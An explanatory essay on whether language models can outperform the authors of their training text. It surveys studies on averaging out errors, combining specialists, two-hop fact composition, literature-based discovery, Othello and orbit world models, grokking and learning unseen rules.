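Nobody can control how real chess players' mistakes are spread, so in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) invented a world of facts and simulated authors to write about it. They took the structure of part of Wikidata, a public database of facts, and gave everything in it a fictional name so that a model couldn't have learned the answers elsewhere. Each simulated author believed some true facts and some false ones, which the researchers made by replacing the correct answer with another item of the same type, such as one country with another. The simulated authors wrote paragraphs of simple sentences in the form "The [relation] of [thing] is [answer]". The researchers then trained GPT-2 on these paragraphs and tested it on completing sentences of that form.

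In the experiment on averaging out errors, called skill denoising, each author knew only 20 percent of the facts. With 100 authors, the model's accuracy was over 80 percent. On a typical fact, about 20 authors gave the true answer while the other 80 gave many different false ones, so the true answer was usually the most common, though far from a majority. At a temperature of 1, accuracy stayed close to the authors' own 20 percent, as Zhang and colleagues' theorem predicts. The result depends heavily on the errors being random, because if the 80 authors had all believed the same false rumour, the model would have learned it too.

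Real misconceptions are often shared like this, and then it matters who is writing. The theorem that a model can't beat its best author assumed that everyone is equally likely to write about everything. Abreu and colleagues drop that assumption. Let $r_x(a)$ be author $a$'s expected score on question $x$, and let $g(a \mid x)$ be the share of the text on that question which comes from $a$. With two authors, $a$ and $b$, and no change of temperature, transcendence requires that, averaged over the test questions,

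$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_x(a)-r_x(b))\,(g(a\mid x)-g(b\mid x))\big] > 0$$

For the model to beat both authors, each must tend to write more where they are the more accurate of the two. Suppose a doctor and a lawyer are each right 90 percent of the time in their own field and 30 percent of the time in the other's. On a test with equal numbers of medical and legal questions, each scores 60 percent. If each wrote 80 percent of the text on their own field, a model that copied the mixture would score $0.8\times0.9+0.2\times0.3$, or 78 percent, and so beat them both even at a temperature of 1. If they wrote equally about everything, the model would score 60 percent, and if each wrote 80 percent of the text on the other's field, it would score 42 percent.

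The condition is necessary but not sufficient. If the doctor were better at both subjects and wrote more about both, the condition would hold, but adding the lawyer's text would make the model worse than the doctor.

Abreu and colleagues call this mechanism skill selection. To test it, they divided the fictional facts into 5,000 subjects and simulated authors with different expertise who knew only 1 or 10 percent of all the facts. The setting $\alpha$ controlled how strongly authors favored subjects they knew well. An author who was right about a fraction $s$ of a subject wrote down each fact in it with probability $\alpha s + (1-\alpha)$. With enough authors, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect, and it rose as $\alpha$ increased from 0.8 to 1.

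Those authors are fairly disciplined about sticking to subjects they know. Even at 0.8, someone who is right about 90 percent of a subject writes down 92 percent of its facts, while someone who is right about 1 percent writes down about 21 percent. The researchers also seem to have generated the non-specialists' errors by random swaps again, so ordinary averaging probably explains part of the result. The experiment is good evidence that a model can combine the knowledge of many narrow specialists, but weaker evidence that it can do so when everyone else believes the same falsehood.

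On some subjects, the people who write the most know the least. Cunningham (2023) gives conspiracy theories and pseudoscience as examples in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*. He notes that a model will answer questions about water like a hydrologist and questions about astrology like an astrologer.

A model might avoid this if it learned which sources to trust as well as how much each one writes. In one experiment in *Taken out of context* (2023), models saw conflicting descriptions of chatbots from two news sources, along with unattributed examples that agreed with the more reliable source. They learned to give that source's answers. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, argue that pretraining teaches models to recognise truthful kinds of writer. They found that training a model to answer one set of questions truthfully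 made it more truthful on unrelated topics, and that they could predict from its internal state, before it answered, whether the answer would be true. The text still has to contain something that separates reliable writers from unreliable ones, which the researchers in *Taken out of context* supplied through the unattributed examples.

### An old effect that fades near the top

Many readers thought "transcendence" was a grand name for something statisticians had known about for over a century. Francis Galton found that the average of a fairground crowd's guesses at the weight of an ox was more accurate than most individual guesses. Machine-learning researchers routinely combine weak models into stronger ensembles. Cunningham cites research going back to the 1950s in which simple formulas outperformed experts at clinical judgment. Programmable Mutter's *When AIs outperform the experts that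 train them, is that AGI?* welcomes the chess paper as evidence that models extract and organise a group's knowledge rather than reason for themselves. Zhang and colleagues largely agree, writing that their results offer no evidence that a model can produce solutions a human expert couldn't devise.

The criticism is fair about the principle, but it overlooks that the chess model can't simply count votes. Galton's crowd all judged the same ox, whereas most chess positions after about the fifteenth move occur only once in the data. The model has to estimate what many players would have done in a position that none of them faced, accurately enough that the most likely move is better than the one a typical player would choose. A single network does this without labels showing which players were good at what.

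A more serious criticism is that the advantage fades at the level of strong players, where it would matter most. In *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) trained a model called Allie on 91 million Lichess games by players of all levels, and gave it both players' ratings for each game. When set to play like a 2500-rated player and always choose the most likely move, Allie performed at about 2260 against opponents rated 2500, and lost three quarters of its games against players above 2400. Picking the most likely move doesn't replace the calculation that strong players do before they move. Another version, which looked a few moves ahead before choosing, guided by its own predictions of who would win, performed at 2528.

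Badanin's results support the same conclusion. He further trained copies of his model on the games of 14 top players, past and present. Every copy's rating stayed within about 40 points of the original model's. The copy trained on Hikaru Nakamura's games moved closest to its player's style and also lost the most strength.

We should expect this because the best people in a field make fewer careless mistakes, so there is less for averaging to remove. There are also fewer of them, and when only one person in the world can answer a question, everyone else outvotes that person. The errors that the best people still make are more likely to come from something that nobody in the field has noticed.

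Skill selection doesn't fade in this way, because it depends on people knowing different things rather than on their being careless. It could let a model outscore every specialist on a broad test like MMLU, however good they were, while only matching each of them in their own field. Cunningham distinguishes between beating the best person over a whole set of questions and beating the best answer anyone gave to each question. He argues that removing noise and combining expertise can achieve the first but not the second, which would need something more, such as drawing a conclusion that no single author drew.

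The best-author limit is therefore false as a general rule. ChessFormer 1000 exceeded it on one narrow task after learning only from weak players' games, and a model can exceed it on tests that cover many fields without beating the leading specialist in any of them. But if the task is narrow and the best people at it rarely make careless mistakes, averaging and selection give little reason to expect a model to beat them.

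## Drawing conclusions that no single author drew

One paper may report that patients with a certain disease have thick blood. Another, in a journal that specialists in the disease never read, may report that some food thins the blood. Together they suggest a treatment that neither mentions. Averaging out errors or choosing among specialists can't produce this suggestion, because both require someone to have already written the answer.

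### Undiscovered public knowledge

Don Swanson, a mathematician and information scientist, called such conclusions "undiscovered public knowledge". Bekhuis (2006), in *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining*, explains that Swanson had in mind pairs of research literatures whose findings fit together, even though they share no articles and their authors are unaware of each other. His 1986 example linked fish oil to Raynaud's syndrome, in which cold cuts off blood flow to the fingers.

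*EpiphaNet*, which describes a software tool for finding such links, sets out the steps. A search of the articles on Raynaud's turns up a few reports that patients have unusually viscous blood and stiff red blood cells. A search of blood research, leaving out any title that mentions Raynaud's, then finds articles showing that dietary fish oil makes blood less viscous and red cells more flexible. So fish oil might help people with Raynaud's.

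The conclusion doesn't strictly follow, because thick blood might be a side effect of the disease, in which case thinning it wouldn't reduce the attacks. Swanson's hypothesis needed a trial. DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah (1989), in *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon*, randomly assigned 32 patients to capsules of fish oil or olive oil. After six weeks, in the fish-oil group, the median time before cold brought on an attack had risen from 31.3 to 46.5 minutes.

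Swanson came across this link by accident, then looked for others and found a series of connections between migraine and magnesium. He and Neil Smalheiser wrote a program, ARROWSMITH, that lists the terms shared by two sets of article titles and filters out several thousand uninformative words.

Even though a program can do this, the medical literature still contains undiscovered knowledge because it contains far too many possible connections. Wren (2004), in *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships*, built a network from 12.9 million records in MEDLINE, an index of medical research. The network had 112,805 terms, which make about 6.4 billion possible pairs, but only 10.9 million pairs had ever appeared together in a record. Yet most terms were linked to any given starting term through some third term. When Wren ranked terms by how many such links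 they shared with Raynaud's, fish oil came 1,025th. It came 1,512th under a measure that gave more weight to informative links.

The rank may be low partly because little came of the idea. Wren found only five papers that mentioned both fish oil and Raynaud's, and three of them were about text mining. Still, someone working down the list in 1986 would have had to recognise that fish oil was more promising than a thousand other candidates.

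### Joining facts that different authors know

Abreu and colleagues tested a much simpler version of the problem, which they call skill generalisation, in their invented world. This time each simulated author knew one subject and wrote nothing false. Suppose one author knows that Glimmerhold died in Galadron Abyss, and another knows that Morrathis Voidstrider governs Galadron Abyss. Neither knows who governs the place where Glimmerhold died. Researchers call a question like "Who governs the place where Glimmerhold died?" a two-hop question, because answering it takes two linked facts, here connected by Galadron Abyss.

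The researchers trained a one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 on 6 million paragraphs of single facts. They added up to 80,000 two-hop statements for which one author knew both facts, so that the model could learn what such statements look like. Then they tested it on about 65,000 others that required facts from different authors.

The model had learned nearly all the single facts, but even with all 80,000 examples it got only 34 percent of the test questions right. A shortcut such as ignoring Glimmerhold and naming the most common head of government would score 20 percent. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of two-hop examples. Varying the wording of the single facts raised accuracy to 37 percent, while varying the wording of the two-hop examples made no difference.

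Abreu and colleagues offer a simple account of why more examples should help. A model can memorise every two-hop statement separately, or it can store the single facts along with a rule for chaining them. If $D$ is the set of two-hop statements in the training data, $F$ the set of single facts, and $\kappa$ the fixed cost of the rule, chaining is at least as simple as memorising when

$$|D| \ge |F| + \kappa$$

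The invented world had about 54,500 single facts, so storing those facts and a rule for chaining them should take less space than memorising 80,000 examples, unless the rule takes as much space as 25,500 memorised entries. The model still failed on two thirds of the questions. Perhaps the rule does take that much space in this kind of network, or perhaps, as with multiplication, ordinary training doesn't reliably find the simple solution.

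*Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* reports a starker failure. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) invented 100,000 people, each with six attributes, such as a birthday and an employer, plus one friend and one enemy. The pretraining text included statements joining two facts, such as the birthday of a person's friend, for some of these people and only single facts for the rest. After pretraining, the researchers trained a small GPT-2 model further on questions and answers about some of the people. With the best mixture of formats, it correctly answered 76 percent of two-hop questions about people in the first group who weren't in this later training. For the second group it scored 1 percent, although it recalled 82 percent of the single facts about them. None of the nine formats the researchers tried raised that score above 2 percent. They conclude that the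 models learned associations about particular people rather than a general method of joining facts.

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers a likely reason why the model of Abreu and colleagues did better. In that study, a small model trained on symbols standing for facts could answer new two-hop questions if it had already used the fact needed for the last step as the last step of another two-hop example. If that fact had appeared only on its own, the model failed, however long the training went on. In the world of Abreu and colleagues, many of the facts needed for the last step had probably appeared in other two-hop examples. Karmim and colleagues made sure that this never happened for their second group.

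Zhang, Wang and colleagues also worked out what goes wrong inside the network, which processes text through a stack of layers. On a two-hop question, the lower layers find the linking item, and the upper layers then have to look up a fact about it. But when the model is learning a single fact, the lower layers do the whole lookup, so the upper layers only learn to pass the answer on. When the researchers changed the design so that text went through the same layers twice, the model could also use its single-fact lookup for the last step, and it could answer all the kinds of two-hop question they tested.

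### Writing out the middle step

All these tests required an immediate answer, but models do much better when they can write down the linking item first. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, taught four models, including GPT-4o, which fictional characters were married to each other and where each spouse was born. Asked directly for the birthplace of Russ's spouse, the models did no better than chance, though they could recall both facts separately. When they first wrote that Russ was married to Hay, they usually answered correctly. In Abreu and colleagues' experiment, writing out the middle step raised accuracy from 34 percent to over 60 percent.

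Once the model has written "Hay", it only has to recall where Hay was born, which it has practised. Abreu and colleagues point out that this turns the task back into skill selection, since for each step, some author knows the answer. Many current models write out long reasoning before they answer, so failures in a single pass are weak evidence of what those models can do.

Models can sometimes combine facts without writing out their reasoning. Balesni and colleagues found that models could combine two new facts if both had appeared in the same training document or were both in the prompt. Models could also sometimes combine a new fact with one learned in pretraining. For example, a model taught that the fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language was Scala could then answer questions about who created her favourite language. Accuracy averaged about 20 percent across 17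 sets of facts like this. The correct answers show that the models combined the facts themselves, because nobody had written anything about these people that could give the answers away.

It is harder to be sure with real people. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model might answer "the United States" only because it has often seen that country mentioned alongside Johansson, so the researchers excluded questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training.

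This pattern is unhelpful for making discoveries. Models most easily join facts that already appear together in one document, but Swanson's two literatures had no documents in common. Two-hop questions also specify which connections to follow. "Where was Russ's spouse born?" identifies both steps, finding the spouse and then the birthplace, but "What might help people with Raynaud's?" contains no hint that blood viscosity matters. Written reasoning makes it easy for a model to follow connections it has been given, but these experiments didn't test whether a model can find them itself.

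### Inferring a fact from thousands of hints

Some conclusions depend on far more than two statements. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein and colleagues tested whether a model could reach one by training GPT-3.5 to state distances between known cities and a place called "City 50337", which was really Paris. One distance puts the place on a circle around the known city. A second usually narrows it to the two points where the circles cross, and a third picks one of them. No training example named Paris, and every known city was at least 2,000 kilometres from it. The model still identified the city and what people ate there more often than chance would explain, without writing out any reasoning.

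In another task, each training example showed the result of a coin flip, and the model learned to identify whether the coin was biased, which no single flip can show. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all the tasks the researchers compared, but performance was unreliable, and GPT-3.5 failed to work out some simple mathematical functions from example inputs and outputs.

The experiment made the task easy in two ways. The model had about 5,000 examples for each hidden city, while Swanson had a few reports. The model had also learned a lot about Paris in earlier training, so it only had to link a new label to that existing information. Forming a new concept, as Kepler did when he worked out that planets move in ellipses, would be much more impressive.

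Later work has extended the method to other kinds of inference. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) studies models that learn facts from text and later use them to explain examples of behaviour. It discusses related research in which models trained only on examples of a behaviour could describe that behaviour in words. It also suggests that the same kind of inference could explain how models learn which sources to trust. If so, the ability to draw conclusions across documents would help a model choose among specialists.

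### Why models made so few connections

Patel raised the best-known objection to this. In a question reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh's Question* (2025), he observed that models have memorised almost all human knowledge, and asked why they hadn't made "a single new connection that has led to a discovery". He thought a moderately intelligent person who had memorised that much would notice when two things caused the same symptom and see a possible cure.

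Tyler Cowen, the economist who writes the blog, joked in 2023 that models probably had made such connections, but nobody had asked for them. By 2025 he was less sure. The two-hop experiments partly support his original claim, since a model that can't connect two facts silently may do so easily when a question points to the link. But a person who knows to ask that question has already found much of the connection.

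*AI Daydreaming*, an essay by Gwern, responds to Patel by proposing that models should look for connections between unrelated subjects when nobody has asked them anything. Developers could then use the best results to train later models. Checking the 6.4 billion pairs of terms in Wren's network at one cent each would cost $64 million, which a large company could afford. The harder problem is judging the results. If the model wrongly approved one pair in a thousand, people would have 6.4 million false leads to investigate.

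According to Slashdot, Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, argued that models only fill in the blanks between known facts, and that breakthroughs require them to question their training data. That may be true of discoveries that overturn accepted ideas, but it doesn't explain why models haven't made the kind Patel described, because Swanson also filled in a blank between known facts.

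People also miss connections. Farmers bred animals selectively for thousands of years before Darwin and Wallace proposed that something similar happens in nature. But Patel's point was that a model, unlike any farmer, has read nearly everything.

The general puzzle of why AI systems make no discoveries is out of date, because in 2026 they settled several famous mathematical problems that had been open for decades. Patel's medical example is different because a computer can check a proof, but a doctor has to test a proposed cure on patients. Until then, a good suggestion may look no different from thousands of bad ones.

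### Testing a model that stops in the past

To test whether a model can make connections, developers could train it only on text from before some date and ask it for later discoveries. *Language models can generate superior text compared to their input* quotes Yudkowsky's version of this test. Developers would train a model on scientific papers up to 2010, each labelled with its date and title, then give it titles from 2020 and ask it to write the papers.

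Researchers in text mining had been running a simpler form of this test for years. *Supervised Learning Based Hypothesis Generation from Biomedical Literature* describes a program that searched for the link between fish oil and Raynaud's using only sentences from before 1986. In one experiment, the researchers gave the program both fish oil and Raynaud's and it had to find what connected them, which is far easier than starting from Raynaud's alone. Bekhuis noted that developers nearly always tested these programs on Swanson's discoveries, and proposed using other well-established findings, each with its own cut-off date.

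Keeping later text out of a language model's training data is difficult. Old books get new introductions, scanned documents have the wrong dates, and people edit web pages years after publishing them. A single sentence about fish oil and Raynaud's could spoil the test. To check for leaks, researchers can search the training text for the discovery and ask the model about unrelated later events. If a model whose training text supposedly ends in 1985 can describe the Chernobyl accident of 1986, later text has leaked into its training data.

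The questions can also give away the answer. Asking whether fish oil helps with Raynaud's reveals the connection, and giving a model the title of a 2020 paper may reveal its main result. A fairer test would be to ask only what might help with Raynaud's and count the wrong suggestions that come before the right one. Finding fish oil among a thousand suggestions would not be much better than Wren's method of counting shared links.

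Language models outdid neuroscientists on BrainBench, a test of picking out the real results of recent studies. This shows that published research contains clues that experts miss about how experiments will turn out. But it is only a partial example of drawing conclusions that no single author drew, because a scientist had already decided which experiments were worth doing.

A clear success with a strictly enforced cut-off date would show that the evidence for a discovery was already in print and that a model could put it together. Failure would be harder to interpret because less text survives from earlier periods, so the model would probably be weaker than a modern one. One commenter on Yudkowsky's proposal also pointed out that ordinary training isn't designed to produce forecasts. It mixes papers from different years, so a model gets little practice at predicting the research that follows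 a given date.

### What a model can't learn by reading

Even an ideal model would fail to write many of the papers of 2020. Commenters on the proposal gave the example of a species of bacteria that nobody had found by 2010 and whose properties nobody could work out from first principles. A model could write a convincing paper about such a species, but it would be "a piece of fiction that could have been written in 2010".

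Another commenter replied with the story of Darwin, who saw an unusually shaped orchid and correctly predicted that a moth with a very long proboscis fed from it. A good enough reasoner might likewise infer a surprising amount from old papers. But Darwin's prediction started from an observation, and no one could know it was right until someone found the moth.

Swanson's case had a similar gap. The published research gave good reason to think that fish oil would help people with Raynaud's. But when doctors tested it by putting patients' hands in cold water to trigger attacks, they found that it helped only those with the primary form, which isn't caused by another disease. Among primary patients whose attacks they could trigger at the start of the trial, the doctors could no longer trigger attacks in five of the 11 taking fish oil, compared with one of the nine taking olive oil.

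## Whether better prediction brings a deeper grasp of the world described

A program can suggest fish oil for Raynaud's syndrome by counting shared terms, without representing blood or fingers. A physiologist could make the same suggestion by considering how easily thick blood flows through a narrowed vessel, and could then predict the effect of a blood-thinning drug. Neither one right answer nor a low prediction loss shows which of the two a language model resembles.

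### Can text alone carry meaning?

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a model trained only to predict text cannot learn what the text means. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers use them to convey, which is usually about something outside language. The training text contains only the expressions, so they think a model cannot learn the relation from any amount of it.

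Bender and Koller illustrate this with a thought experiment about an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and chat by telegraph. A very clever octopus taps the undersea cable, learns from statistics alone to predict B's replies, then cuts the cable and takes B's place. It can handle small talk. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, it can answer "Cool idea, great job!", because B often said that in reply to similar-sounding messages. But when a bear chases A and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus has no useful answer. When Bender and Koller asked GPT-2 a similar question, it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!"

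The bear example was a poor forecast of where chatbots would fail, since current assistants answer such questions sensibly. The octopus learned only from two people's chat, while language models train on survival manuals and accounts of bear attacks. Today's assistants also learn from images, human ratings and the results of their own actions, so the argument's premise that a system has only text no longer applies to them.

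Whether text alone can teach meaning, even in principle, remains open. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes a formal argument by Merrill and colleagues. If every expression keeps the same value wherever it appears, a learner can emulate meaning from the assertions in a text alone. If the value can change with context, as it does for "here" or "she", the task can become uncomputable, meaning that no program could do it in every case. On the other side, Piantadosi and Hill argue that much of a concept's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts, and text records many of these relations. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) adds that people produced their writing while dealing with the world, so it is not a collection of arbitrary marks.

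Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, objects that text holds too little information about the physical world. In talks, he has compared the training data of language models with what a four-year-old has seen in about 16,000 waking hours. At roughly 2 megabytes a second through the optic nerves, the child has taken in about $1.15\times10^{14}$ bytes. At 3 bytes each, the 33 trillion tokens used to train DeepSeek's model come to slightly less. Much of what the child sees is how objects fall, roll and block one another, which people rarely write down because everyone knows it.

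Counting bytes probably overstates the child's advantage, since one moment of vision is nearly the same as the next. Patel's reply about people who cannot see also applies, but blind people still learn about objects by touch and movement, which a text-only model can't do.

The opposing view starts from the fact that predicting text and compressing it are the same task. A program can store a token in about $-\log_2 p$ bits, where $p$ is the probability a model gave it. If a model gives the next three words after "She put the kettle" probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, they take 1, 2 and 3 bits, so a lower loss means a smaller file. The smallest file for a thousand years of planetary positions might contain little more than the law of gravity, the masses, and the starting positions and velocities. On this view, a model that compresses text well enough must represent the processes behind it,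 because nothing else is as compact. But this describes the best possible compression, and training stops well short of that, so researchers have to look inside networks to find out what they have learned.

### A board inside the network

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A written record of a game lists only the squares played, so to know which moves are legal, a reader has to work out the current colour of every disc.

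*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained a small GPT network on 20 million records of random legal Othello games. Each move was one of 60 tokens, and nobody gave the network the rules or told it which squares were next to each other. On new games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent before training. Memorization can't explain this, because another copy, trained without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, still had an error rate of only 0.02 percent, even though this removed a quarter of all possible games from its training.

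They then looked for the board inside the network using a probe, a small separate program trained to predict some fact from the numbers inside a network. This one predicted whether each square was black, white or empty. Because a probe might compute the board itself instead of reading it from the network, they also tried one on a network with random weights, where it got about 26 percent of squares wrong. On the trained network, it got as few as 1.7 percent wrong.

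That showed the information was there, but not that the network used it. The researchers took games in progress and adjusted the network's internal numbers until the probe read one square differently, for example as black instead of white. If the network relied on this internal board, it should now predict the moves that would be legal on the altered one. Across 1,000 positions, its predictions averaged 0.12 errors when checked against the altered board, compared with 2.68 without the adjustment. Even for boards that no legal game could produce, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

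One weakness was that this probe was itself a small neural network, and simpler linear probes, which only take weighted sums, did badly. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes had done badly because the network recorded each disc as belonging to the current player or the opponent, rather than as black or white. A linear probe for that distinction was up to 99.6 percent accurate, and they could change the internal board by simple addition. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) repeated the search on seven kinds of model, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and also found evidence for an internal board.

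The network doesn't always seem to need its internal board, though. Nanda and colleagues found that late in the game it often computed the right moves at an earlier layer than the full board. They suggest that it also has simpler methods for positions with few empty squares. Changing the internal board still changed its predictions in those positions, so it apparently used both the board and the simpler methods.

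These results count against the idea that text gives a network only surface statistics. They count less against Bender and Koller's argument, because nothing connects the internal board to actual discs, and the same network would work equally well for a different game with the same structure. It learned how the parts of the game relate to one another, but not what they refer to. For surpassing human understanding, learning those relations seems more important. A model that correctly predicted how a disease would progress would be valuable even if it couldn't recognise a patient in a photograph.

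Evidence from ordinary language models is less complete. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Gurnee and Tegmark could read the coordinates of cities and the dates of historical events from Llama-2 with linear probes. The changes to the Othello board showed that the model used its representation of the board, but reading out coordinates and dates doesn't show that Llama-2 uses them. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) reviews work in which researchers mapped language models' representations of words onto vision models' representations of images. This suggests that text preserves much of the structure that people get from sight.

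### Accurate orbits from the wrong law

A network can hardly predict legal Othello moves without tracking most of the board, but there is more than one way to predict the path of a planet. Kepler described orbits as ellipses, while Newton explained them with a force that also accounts for tides and falling apples.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested which kind of knowledge a network would acquire. They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with up to ten planets, and trained a network with 109 million parameters to predict the planets' next positions. On systems it hadn't been trained on, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 percent of the variation in position.

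The researchers reasoned that a network that had learned Newton's law should need only a few examples to learn anything that follows from it. So they fine-tuned (further trained) their network to predict the gravitational force on each planet. Given 1 percent of the true forces for our solar system, it predicted the rest poorly. They then fine-tuned it on thousands of simulated systems and searched for the formula that best described its answers. In Newton's law, the force is proportional to $m_1m_2/r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses and $r$ is the distance between them. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't depend on distance. A simple method that used the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law from all five samples, so the test was possible to pass.

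Vafa and colleagues also gave a small version of the test to o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose training data certainly covered Newton's law. Each model received a planet's positions and ten of the force values, not labelled as forces, and had to fill in the rest. Most of the results were poor. The test covered only five solar systems, and none of these models is current, but the results suggest that a model can state a law and still fail to use it where it applies.

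Their Othello results were more mixed. When they fine-tuned a network to reproduce the board, it often got squares wrong in ways that didn't change which moves were legal, as though it had kept only what it needed to predict moves. Yet learning to predict moves helped with other questions. A transformer trained first on moves and then on whether black or white had more discs was right 96 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for one that started from random weights.

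Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, reply that fine-tuning can destroy the knowledge it is supposed to measure. They repeated the orbit experiment but left the network unchanged and read the forces with a linear probe. On systems unlike those in training, the probe's readings had a correlation of 0.91 with the true forces, compared with 0.45 for a probe using only the raw positions and 0.05 for the fine-tuned network. They found that fine-tuning on such narrow data, in which every star had the same mass, weakened the network's representation of speed and distance.

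Their probe still didn't recover Newton's law. The formula that best fitted its readings included $1/r^2$, but it also had an extra term and lacked the product of the masses. The network seems to have held information closely related to the force, but not a general law of gravity.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) instead blame how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and made each interval a separate token. The network began training with no information about which intervals were next to each other, and the map it learned remained too distorted to give accurate distances. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers and added noise during training to keep small errors from building up. They then varied how many past positions the network could use, and measured how well linear probes could read out forces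 and the dimensions of the ellipse, with 1 as a perfect score.

| Past positions available | Score for forces | Score for ellipse dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

Given a long history of positions, the network fitted an ellipse and followed it, as Kepler would have. Given only two positions, it couldn't fit an ellipse well and worked with forces instead. The ellipse-fitting network predicted better because using many positions reduces the effect of noise. The better predictions came with the shallower account of the physics, which is the clearest evidence here that a lower loss doesn't guarantee deeper understanding.

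But little in the data would have led the network to do anything else. Both sets of simulations left out the planets' pull on one another, so every orbit was an ellipse. Kepler's description predicts those orbits as well as Newton's does.

### When more training changes the method

A network can also replace a shallow method with a better one during training, without any new data. The best-known example is in *Grokking*, where Power and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on arithmetic that wraps around like the hours on a clock. On a clock with 97 hours, for instance, 90 + 10 is 3. One network was trained on half of the division table for this clock. It got nearly all of that half right within 1,000 training steps, but took close to a million to do as well on the other half, which it had not been trained on. The paper calls this delayed generalisation "grokking".

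Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what changes inside such a network in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible sums on a 113-hour clock. At first it memorised the answers. It then gradually built a method that treats each number as an angle. For an angle $w = 2\pi k/113$, where $k$ is a whole number, the network can combine $a$ and $b$ using the identity

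$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

The network scores each possible answer $c$ by $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is correct. Adding the scores for several frequencies $w$ separates the correct answer from wrong answers that score almost as high at a single frequency. This method works for sums that never appeared in training, which a memorised table would not contain.

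The network switched methods because training also penalised large weights, and memorising thousands of separate answers takes more weight than rotating angles. Once the general method worked, training gradually removed the memorised answers. Accuracy on new sums jumped only near the end, although the general method had been developing for thousands of steps. Accuracy on the training examples didn't reveal the change because it had been nearly perfect throughout.

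It is much less clear how often this happens in large language models. Most of them go through the bulk of their training text only about once, so they don't spend long repeating examples they have already memorised. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, examined copies of OLMoE, an open model with 7 billion parameters, saved at different points in its training. They report that performance on related test questions kept improving after the loss on some groups of training text had levelled off, and that this happened at different times for different groups. That resembles grokking, but it is weaker evidence than the clock arithmetic, where researchers identified both the old method and the new one. One of the two-hop experiments also showed that more training doesn't always help.

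### A rule that similarity gets wrong

*Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (Gray, 2026) tests sceptics' common claim that neural networks can only interpolate, meaning that they handle a new case by its similarity to training cases. If the claim is true, a model might never get far beyond the patterns in its training text. The paper uses a problem on which similarity provably gives the wrong answer.

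Each example was a row of cells containing 0 or 1. At each step, a cell becomes 1 if an odd number of cells among itself and its two neighbours contain 1, and 0 otherwise. Three cells can form eight patterns, and Gray hid the result for one of them by not scoring the network wherever that pattern appeared. Suppose the hidden pattern is 111, which should give 1. The most similar patterns, 110, 101 and 011, all give 0. Of the seven visible patterns, four give 0 and three give 1. Gray proves that several standard methods based on similarity must therefore get the hidden pattern wrong.

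The network could still find the answer because it had to predict four steps in a row. A wrong value for the hidden pattern at one step causes errors in neighbouring cells at the next, and training did score those errors. In short training runs, a two-layer transformer recovered the missing result in only 8 of 80 attempts. When Gray trained it for longer on the patterns that had failed at first, it succeeded in 47 of 60. Gray analysed two fully successful networks, and in both the calculation matched the true rule.

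This disproves the claim that transformers can only interpolate, but it doesn't show how often language models do more. Gray calls it a proof of possibility from tiny networks and artificial data. The missing result could also be worked out from the data, since two steps of the sequence were enough to determine it. The network inferred it from indirect evidence, much as GPT-3.5 identified Paris from distances.

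Gray's network received its own predicted probabilities as input for the next step, whereas pretraining normally uses the real text at each step. This let training trace a later error back to its cause. When Gray's network predicted only one step at a time, on a related rule, it never recovered the hidden results.

A second experiment used ordinary next-token training, which is closer to how language models learn. The network had to identify two operations that linked a set of numbers, then apply them to a new number. Gray left one pair of operations out of training each time. On the four pairs that Gray examined closely, average accuracy ranged from 28 to 73 percent, while the best similarity-based method reached 18 percent. However, the training data included each operation in other pairs, and there is no proof that similarity-based methods must fail on this task.

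### Breadth, accuracy and depth

More text gives a model greater breadth, because the model can learn about subjects that a smaller collection leaves out. It also improves accuracy quite predictably, at least as measured by the loss. Depth, by contrast, means having an account of a subject that also works for questions unlike those in training, as Newton's law of gravitation does for tides.

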